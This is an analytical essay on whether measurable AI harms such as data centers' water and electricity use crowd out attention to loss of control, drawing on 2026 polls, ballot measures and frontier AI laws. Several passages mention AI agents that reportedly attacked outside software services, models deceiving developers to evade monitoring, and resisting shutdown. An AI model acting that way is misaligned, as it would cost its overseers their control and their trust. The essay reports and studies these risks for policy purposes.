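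These shares are approximate. The researchers sorted 1,060 effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of them in a clearly wrong category. Such errors matter most for small categories. Only about 300 articles mentioned environmental harm, so a few hundred mistakes could greatly change that figure, but would be unlikely to move it to the top of the list.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses a different set of categories. The largest category in the United States was "socioeconomic and environmental" risks, at 37.3% of articles. Inequality and lost jobs probably account for most of that category, so the figure doesn't show that environmental harm dominated the news. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of US articles, but that category combines the danger of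 losing control of AI with ordinary malfunctions. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning outlets more about extinction.

The six-country results don't independently confirm the other study's results, because both studies took articles from the same database and period. Both also left out paywalled articles and non-English news. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had identified.

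More importantly, both studies combine nearly three years of news into a single total for each category, so they show how subjects ranked but not whether coverage of one fell when coverage of another rose. Their data also end two years before the November 2026 votes on data centers. In those two years, environmental coverage could have grown at the expense of coverage of loss of control, or both could have grown. To find out, researchers would need monthly counts through 2026 that separate water and electricity from jobs, and loss of control from chatbot errors.

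### The polls of 2026

In a July survey of 3,424 American adults, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% in 2025 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, and EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey. Concern rose most among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%. The share of all adults who expected AI to do the environment more harm than good also rose, from 33% to 47%.

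Worry about losing control of AI was also widespread. The table compares the July survey with three polls from the fall: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026); and a poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The table follows the wording of the published reports.

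| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labow (July) | Concern about "the environmental impacts of AI" | 53% extremely or very concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (September) | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (September) | Which is more concerning: "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" | 52% use by humans, 33% autonomous agents |
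| Fortune (October) | Importance of the US government ensuring "that AI stays under human control" | About 80% extremely or very important |
| ABC News (October) | Risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI" | 33% high risk |

The 73% figure for survival and the 53% figure for the environment don't show that more people worry about survival, because only the 73% includes people who were "somewhat" concerned. Counting only the strongest answers to the survival question gives 38%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 53% either, because "very concerned" was the highest option on the scale in one poll and the second-highest in the other.

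The wording of questions about extinction also makes a large difference. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In a poll by ABC and its partners a month later, only a third called the risk of extinction high. Many people apparently think extinction is possible but don't expect it. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs.

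Comparisons within one poll are more reliable than comparisons across polls. In AP-NORC's October poll, about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. Smaller majorities said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Loss of control therefore ranked above environmental harm, although only environmental harm has regularly published figures. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll does not show which one they would give up. Quinnipiac's question about humans and autonomous agents required a choice, but neither option was a measured harm. Pollsters could usefully ask whether Congress should spend its next month on data centers' use of water and electricity or on the danger of losing control of AI.

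To show whether concern about loss of control fell as concern about the environment rose, pollsters would need to ask about both in the same years. Among these polls, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the closest match to the environmental trend. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

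This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. In AP-NORC's October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that limiting AI's environmental harm was highly important. If concern about the environment displaced fear of extinction, that fear should have grown more slowly among liberals than among conservatives. Both worries may instead come from a growing dislike of AI or the companies behind it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These are group averages, so the liberals who worry about the environment may not be the ones who worry about extinction.

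Recent events could also explain much of the fear. Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting on their own, while leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Such warnings could work like Kingdon's focusing events, and they may have increased worry about loss of control more than any news about data centers reduced it.

### From worry to action

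Many Americans also support action on both kinds of problem. In the July survey, most favored policies to limit the number of new data centers. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down rather than stop. Answering a survey question takes only a few seconds, though, and people who support a policy may do nothing further to promote it.

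In an interview with the Associated Press about its October poll, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, but said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. As for where the technology was heading, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels this way might tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity but never attend a meeting about it.

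Campaigners have tested which messages about AI risks could mobilize people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people messages about different risks. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk had the least. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives.

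The results fit the idea that people give less time to existential risk than to other subjects, even when they fear it. But they give little support to the idea that this is because existential risk is hard to measure. Job losses from AI are also hard to measure, and many of the harms that parents fear, such as a child becoming attached to a chatbot, have no agreed unit of measurement. People can easily imagine both of these more successful subjects affecting their own families. People who live near a proposed data center can easily imagine the same of it, whether or not anyone has published its water use.

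Self-reported knowledge is another hint that the public's attention to AI may not have grown as much as its worry. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). This is weak evidence, because people who read more about AI may also become more aware of what they don't know. So pollsters should ask what people have read, discussed or done about each AI problem, as well as how much it worries them.

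Even these questions would not show what people would have done without the news about data centers. Researchers could estimate this by repeatedly surveying the same people in similar towns, some of which receive a proposal for a data center. Suppose the share who had recently read about loss of control rose by six percentage points in towns without a proposal and by two points in towns with one. If the share would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, the proposal reduced the increase by four points. Researchers could then compare towns where the developer published the site's expected water use with towns where it kept the figure secret. If the reduction was larger where the developer published the figure, that would be evidence that the number itself helped draw attention away from loss of control.

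## Where campaigners and lawmakers have put their effort

People who organize a petition or draft a law have to choose a subject, unlike poll respondents, who can worry about everything. If premise 3 is right, we would expect campaigners and lawmakers to have put effort into measured AI harms at the expense of loss of control.

### The campaign against data centers

Planning commission meetings in Howell Township, Michigan, normally draw about three people. In September 2025, hundreds of area residents came to one to oppose a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township then imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer gave up. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* compares this turnout with that of the largest AI safety protest in US history, which drew about 200 people in San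 Francisco in March 2026. Earlier AI safety protests had drawn closer to 25.

The campaign soon reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, an early list, included at least five local measures in four states. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

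Other counts differ. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states, and Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 restrictions. They may have used different dates or definitions, but agree that data centers lost almost everywhere.

Much of the work was local. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. In northern Florida, an organizer with Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. On the industry side, a network linked to Leading the Future,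 a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, spent millions of dollars on races around the country but achieved little, by Ruddock's account.

### Five other explanations

The campaign is large and concerns harms that people can measure, but it supports premise 3 only if the measurements helped it grow. At least five other things could explain its strength: the sites are close to people's homes, they are visible, they affect household bills, environmental groups already existed to fight them, and local governments can refuse them.

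How close a project is to people's homes clearly matters to campaigners. After a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about 100 miles away in Stokes County. The people of Matthews no longer faced living beside it, but the move did little or nothing to reduce the industry's use of water and electricity, so a campaign driven by national totals would have no reason to treat it as a victory.

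A site can be visible and its resource use measured without provoking a movement against it, though. Understanding AI cites the journalist Paresh Dave's observation that the factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. These factories are as visible as data centers, and utilities meter their water and electricity too. Neighbors may tolerate them because, once running, they employ many more people than data centers do.

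Concern about household bills is harder to separate from measurement, because an electricity bill gives a family a number every month. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a February 2026 poll in which participants saw random pairs of issues related to data centers and chose the more worrying one. They chose utility costs 64% of the time and energy consumption 59% of the time. In Georgia, where voters elect the commission that regulates utilities, anger over bills helped Democrats win two of its five seats in 2025. They won a third in November 2026, which gave them control. But a bill doesn't show how much of an increase came from data centers. Showing that would take a published figure of the kind the crowding-out claim is about.

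Existing organizations helped the campaign start quickly. In December 2025, more than 200 groups led by Food and Water Watch, a national environmental organization, asked Congress for a moratorium on data centers. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, that had challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. These groups had members, lawyers and experience with permits before most Americans had heard of a large data center. If the new campaign drew their staff away from other work, it was probably other environmental work. Food and Water Watch, for example, was unlikely to have assigned those people to the risk of losing control of AI.

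Local powers may be the most important of the five. A town can refuse a rezoning request, and residents who know this have a reason to attend the meeting. The news site Heatmap found that more than 25 projects ended in 2025 after local opposition, and that 40% of the projects that met opposition were canceled, according to Understanding AI. When officials blocked one route, campaigners looked for another. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, communities across the country turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, is not on Mahoney's list of ten states that voted, and its residents have few ways to force such a vote.

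Loss of control over AI gives people no such opportunity to act, so someone with a free evening might spend it on the data center issue even if the statistics on both problems were equally good or didn't exist.

Some details of the campaign also suggest that numbers played a small part. Water is the reason press accounts most often give for local opposition, according to Heatmap, although data centers strain the national electricity supply much more than the national water supply. If people objected most to the largest measured harm, electricity should come first. Local water shortages could explain the difference, but residents often lack the local figures. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists secrecy about deals with developers among their complaints, so some of them are angry because they don't have the figures.

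Ohio voters backed data center bans both with and without a numerical limit. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. A proposed statewide ban also set the limit at 25 megawatts, so the four towns that used it probably copied a standard text.

The campaign would probably be strong without statistics, but they may still help. A planning commissioner who has to justify a refusal can cite a site's peak water demand much more easily than its effect on a town's character.

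### A building ban tied to AI safety

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national ban on building data centers for AI. Their bill is unusual because it makes construction depend on safety rules for AI itself.

In the March draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the ban covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale." It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that achieve three things:

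- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity."
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise people's utility bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and the affected communities can reject them.

The bill's case for the ban rests mainly on risks that nobody can measure. It opens with ten warnings or plans from prominent people in technology and business. Most concern jobs or AI's power over society, and one is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out." Only one of the ten is about electricity, and none is about water.

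The bill's reporting rules reverse this emphasis. The Energy Department would have to publish each data center's water use, energy use, emissions, wastewater, noise, wages and number of jobs every quarter. The bill requires no regular report on what the AI running there can do, how often it disobeys instructions or whether anyone has tested it. Passing the bill would therefore widen the gap in measurement between the harms that are already easiest to count and loss of control, even though the lawmakers who wrote it take both kinds of harm seriously.

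Some of the safety language also softened between the Senate and House versions. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a June press release from Ocasio-Cortez's office, summarizes the safety condition as protecting "long-term economic and social stability," while the Senate draft refers to the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez still spoke in the release of AI's "existential harm" to society, but the examples given were surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

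The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. The Associated Press had judged in March that the proposal was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Neither chamber has passed it. The idea has since gained some Republican support. After his party's losses in November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged fellow Republicans to act on a moratorium before their majority ended.

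### Diversion or recruitment

Many of the data center campaign's goals are narrow, which gives some support to people who expect it to divert attention from loss of control. Residents may be satisfied once they stop one project, and Understanding AI doubts that they will stay involved in larger questions about AI. It also notes that blocked projects can move to another county or abroad. Moving a data center from Michigan to the United Arab Emirates would spare Michigan's water, but the data center could still train the same model.

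The groups also distrust one another. Some opponents of the AI industry see talk of extinction as advertising for the industry. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Many AI safety advocates think the water complaints are exaggerated. One of them, the programmer Phil Hazelden, attended a joint protest in Britain in February 2026 and concluded that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb." If campaigners have to avoid mentioning loss of control over AI to keep an alliance together, each success for the alliance may make that risk less visible.

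There is a case that campaigns against data centers recruit people to the AI safety movement rather than divert attention from it. The movement had little public attention to lose, since its protests used to attract 25 people. Its members had mostly tried to persuade experts and company staff in private, so the general public was still open to anyone who could mobilize it. The organizers in San Francisco were pleased to have Sanders on their side. Some local activists also bring up where the technology is heading, so their neighbors may first hear about it at a meeting about a well.

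Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who moved between the two subjects. He was the first member of Congress to support the environmental groups' request for a moratorium. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that when he introduced the bill in March, he called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race." ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on the most advanced systems until federal safety rules exist, and prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. After the election, Sanders told the Senate that the votes on data centers were an "unmistakable message" and used them to argue for action on AI, including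 the superintelligence ban.

This shows that a politician can use anger about data centers to promote a different cause, but not that voters have made the same connection. Piqua residents who voted to keep a data center out of town did not vote on superintelligence, though Sanders cited their vote in support of banning it. Brookings describes data centers as a "convenient proxy" for debates about the future. Such a proxy can represent many worries at once, so Sanders can interpret the vote as fear of losing control, while someone else can interpret it as anger about the cost of living.

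Hawley has also worked on both problems. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. In February 2026 the two senators proposed the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power and disclose their use of utilities.

Events in the fall of 2026 offer another test. Alarm about extinction surged in Congress in September, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade" and reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside software services. The alarm revived the distraction hypothesis. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) complained of "mass panic" and argued for using existing laws instead. Two months later,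 data centers were the AI issue in many campaigns. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, linked them to the cost of living, and Texas's, James Talarico, wanted to end their sales tax exemption.

In August, before the alarm over extinction began, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) had already described data centers' effect on the elections. Data centers were therefore an established campaign issue that the alarm failed to displace, rather than a new one that pushed extinction off the agenda between September and November. They could still have crowded out loss of control, since candidates might have talked about it more if they had not been able to criticize the industry over data centers. There is no record of what the campaigns would otherwise have discussed.

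### Numbers in the rules for frontier AI

Meanwhile, several governments have adopted rules about catastrophic risks from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California was the first US state to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state, and not to punish employees who raise concerns. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

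New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, lawmakers adopted rules for general-purpose models in 2024, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice published a month earlier sets out how companies can comply. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every company signing the code's safety chapter must assess. The European Commission can fine developers under the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

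The US federal government has relied on promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the voluntary review of frontier models. Fortune reports that he had canceled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. On September 29 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

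*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

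Most of these rules depend on numbers, even though they address a risk that has no agreed measure.

| | Models or companies covered | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training; strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
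| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | No fixed number |
| White House accord | Frontier models, with no numerical threshold | No fixed number |

The computing threshold is a *proxy*, something countable that stands in for something that nobody can count directly, which here is how dangerous a model could be. Engineers can estimate the computing used to train a standard language model with a rule of thumb:

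operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU would presume that this model poses a *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the model would fall below California's and New York's thresholds.

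Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a law with a computing threshold will apply. That is an advantage over a rule about "dangerous" models, because a company could dispute the meaning of "dangerous" in court. But the amount of computing used in training is an imperfect guide to danger. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a model can become more capable by doing more computing each time it answers, which the training total leaves out. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

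California's law puts a number on how bad an event must be, in deaths or dollars, but not on how likely it must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to that much harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Regulators can check whether 50 people died, but they can't check whether the chance of losing control was 1% or 0.01%, and the law doesn't require them to.

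Those numbers also exclude some harms. All 50 casualties have to come from a single incident, so neither a slow concentration of power nor a harm that killed one person in each of 500 separate incidents could qualify. When legislators write measurable conditions into a law on hard-to-measure risks, sudden and violent risks fit those conditions best.

California's law may eventually provide a rough indicator of loss of control. Developers must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including a loss of control that causes injury. They must also report cases, outside of deliberate tests, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, with the companies' names removed. Journalists would then have a yearly figure to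 report, as they do with Google's water use. A rise could mean that models had become more deceptive or only that developers had become better at noticing deception.

The EU's code also pushes companies toward measurement. Those that sign its safety chapter must sort systemic risks into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The accord is the exception, since none of its four layers, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), includes a threshold for computing, deaths or damage. That may change, because auditors need a standard for judging a company's controls. For now, the accord is evidence that political leaders can act on a hard-to-measure risk without a numerical threshold, at least when the action is voluntary.

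These rules are hard to reconcile with a strong form of premise 3. Lawmakers in two large states adopted binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, and the EU's rules began to apply that year, as the campaign against data centers was growing. The proposed federal moratorium on data centers has not advanced, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide one. Campaigners have had the most success on the measured harm in towns and on the hard-to-measure risk in state capitals and Brussels, much as one would expect from the powers each level of government has. Water disputes might still have weakened the frontier rules, but the companies' lobbying and fear of losing to China are more obvious causes.

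### How a measured harm lost ground

Biased decisions by algorithms are a different test of whether being measurable is enough to hold lawmakers' attention. Auditors had good ways to measure this bias years before the fight over data centers. If that were enough, laws on bias should have grown stronger.

New York City passed one of the first laws on bias in hiring software, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, called the *selection rate*, then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often to get the *impact ratio*.

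| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

The auditor has to report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the combinations. In this example, the impact ratio is 0.83 for all women and 0.79 for all Black applicants, so only the combined figures show how poorly Black women do. If the software produces scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

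Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but a New York employer with a ratio of 0.6 can comply with the law by publishing it. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, so it measures something different from the error rates that auditors use for loans and courts.

In a study presented in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its software, since rejected candidates could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

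A measurement requirement can produce almost no information if it isn't enforced, and the city did little to enforce this one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

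Colorado took a broader approach in its 2024 law, Senate Bill 205. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and to assess their systems every year. It did not prescribe a particular error rate or ratio. Businesses objected to the cost, and the governor asked for changes when he signed it. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

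Federal policy moved the same way. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to *disparate impact* cases, in which statistics show that a rule harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. That December, he signed an order against state regulation of AI, in which he singled out Colorado's law and suggested it could force models to give false answers. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but left the Act's rules on the systemic risks of frontier models in place.

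By the end of 2025, a harm with established measures had lost ground in several places. That same year, California and New York adopted rules on a risk without such measures, and the EU began to apply its own. This is strong evidence that being measurable is not enough to keep a problem on lawmakers' agenda. The federal retreat had little to do with extinction, so it lends little support to the distraction hypothesis. The administration objected to disparate impact as a legal idea, so better statistics would not have helped and might have strengthened the objection.

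AI bias and data centers' water use can both be measured, so measurability can't explain why bias lost ground in 2025 while water use became a campaign issue. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software made the decision and has no way to find the others it rejected. People who live near a proposed data center know where it will be, who their neighbors are, and when the hearing is.

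### Bills, money and volunteers

Counts of legislation are weak evidence about crowding out. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI in 2025, and by March 2026 lawmakers had proposed temporary bans on new data centers in 11 or 12 states, depending on the count. But legislators introduce many bills that they don't expect to pass, and one bill can take far more hearings and staff time than another. Bills can also be hard to sort by subject. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, for example, belongs under electricity, jobs and AI safety.

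Opposition to data centers certainly draws more protesters than AI safety does, but AI safety could look like the larger cause by dollars. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Local campaigns against data centers depend heavily on volunteers, whose time doesn't appear in budgets. Neither donations nor attendance shows whether a donor or volunteer would have helped the other cause instead.

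Supporters of the two causes have backed opposing candidates at least once. In March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly defeated Nida Allam in a Democratic primary. A political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, while Sanders, whose data center bill came out later that month, endorsed Allam.

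## How measurement shapes safety work at AI companies and evaluators

Voters and lawmakers may neglect loss of control because they have never thought much about it. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities already take severe risks seriously, but they have to divide their time between work that produces numbers and work that doesn't. A well-known economic model shows how this could distort their work even if they are right about which risks matter.

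Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and rewarding one draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers who earn bonuses for their pupils' test scores might spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

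### One measured task and one unmeasured task

A simplified version of the model has one employee at an AI company and two safety tasks. The measured task is running tests that count how often a model helps with dangerous requests. The unmeasured task is looking for dangers that nobody has a test for. The employee willingly gives one unit of effort in total, doesn't care how to divide it, and splits it evenly unless given a reason not to. The value to the company is

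value = √(*m* × *u*)

where *m* is effort on the measured task and *u* is effort on the unmeasured one. An even split gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the most that one unit of effort can produce.

Now suppose the company pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured effort. The employee can earn more without working any harder by moving effort to the measured task, so they move all of it, even if the bonus is tiny. The value falls to √(1 × 0) = 0. The company can't fix this with an equal bonus for the other task, because it can't see how much effort goes into that task. It does better to pay a fixed wage. A promotion or a published paper could have the same effect as a cash bonus.

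The collapse to zero depends on two assumptions. The first is that the employee doesn't care how the effort is split. If neglecting either task instead bothers them as much as losing (*m* − 0.5)² of the bonus would, they choose the *m* that maximizes *b* × *m* − (*m* − 0.5)², which is *m* = 0.5 + *b*/2 for bonuses up to 1.

| | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
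| Any bonus, employee doesn't care about the split | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.2, employee cares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Bonus of 0.6, employee cares | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

A small bonus does almost no damage if the employee cares about both tasks.

The second assumption is that the company needs both tasks, so neglecting either makes the other worthless. If each task is useful by itself and they are equally valuable, the value could be (*m* + *u*)/2, which stays at 0.5 however the employee splits the effort. If unmeasured effort is worth four times as much per unit as measured effort, the value could be 0.2*m* + 0.8*u*. The bonus would then reduce the value from 0.5 to 0.2, a serious but not total loss.

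The example also assumes that total effort is fixed at one unit. If new staff add another half unit of effort for a new testing program, and the existing employee works as before, the value rises to √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71. The example therefore depends on premise 2 again, because measured work does harm only if it takes effort from other work.

Many people went into AI safety because they worry about severe risks, so they probably care how they split their time. Tests for one danger are also useful even if a company ignores another. The model is therefore a reason to expect a tilt toward measured risks at AI companies, but not a collapse of other work. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could reward one team for its test results and pay another a fixed wage to look for dangers that have no tests.

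### Which risks have thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies on severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that one element these policies share is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is measurable, which means that evaluators can build tests whose results closely match the potential for harm. The risk must also be plausible, severe, and impossible to bring about with older tools, and its harm must be immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

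The table compares OpenAI's framework with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| | Risks with capability thresholds | What rests on judgment | Examples of risks without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, nuclear weapons, persuasion |
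| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, some forms of misalignment | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Gradual loss of human influence |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | The overall risk, as argued in published reports | Gradual loss of human influence |

OpenAI's treatment of a risk it used to call "model autonomy" is the clearest sign of a measurement bias. In April 2025 it split this risk into three. Self-improvement, which has its own tests, became a tracked category. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The other two parts were a model's ability to carry out long plans without direction and its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI made these "research categories" because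 it considered its account of how they could cause harm too immature. Resisting shutdown is central to loss of control, but if a model became capable of it, OpenAI would respond under the framework by making the category a tracked one.

OpenAI does promise to develop tests for the research categories. When a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category, the company must also report on safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), so testing for measured risks can lead to work on unmeasured ones. The gap would matter most for a model that could resist shutdown but was mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research. Such a model may be unlikely, because these abilities tend to improve together.

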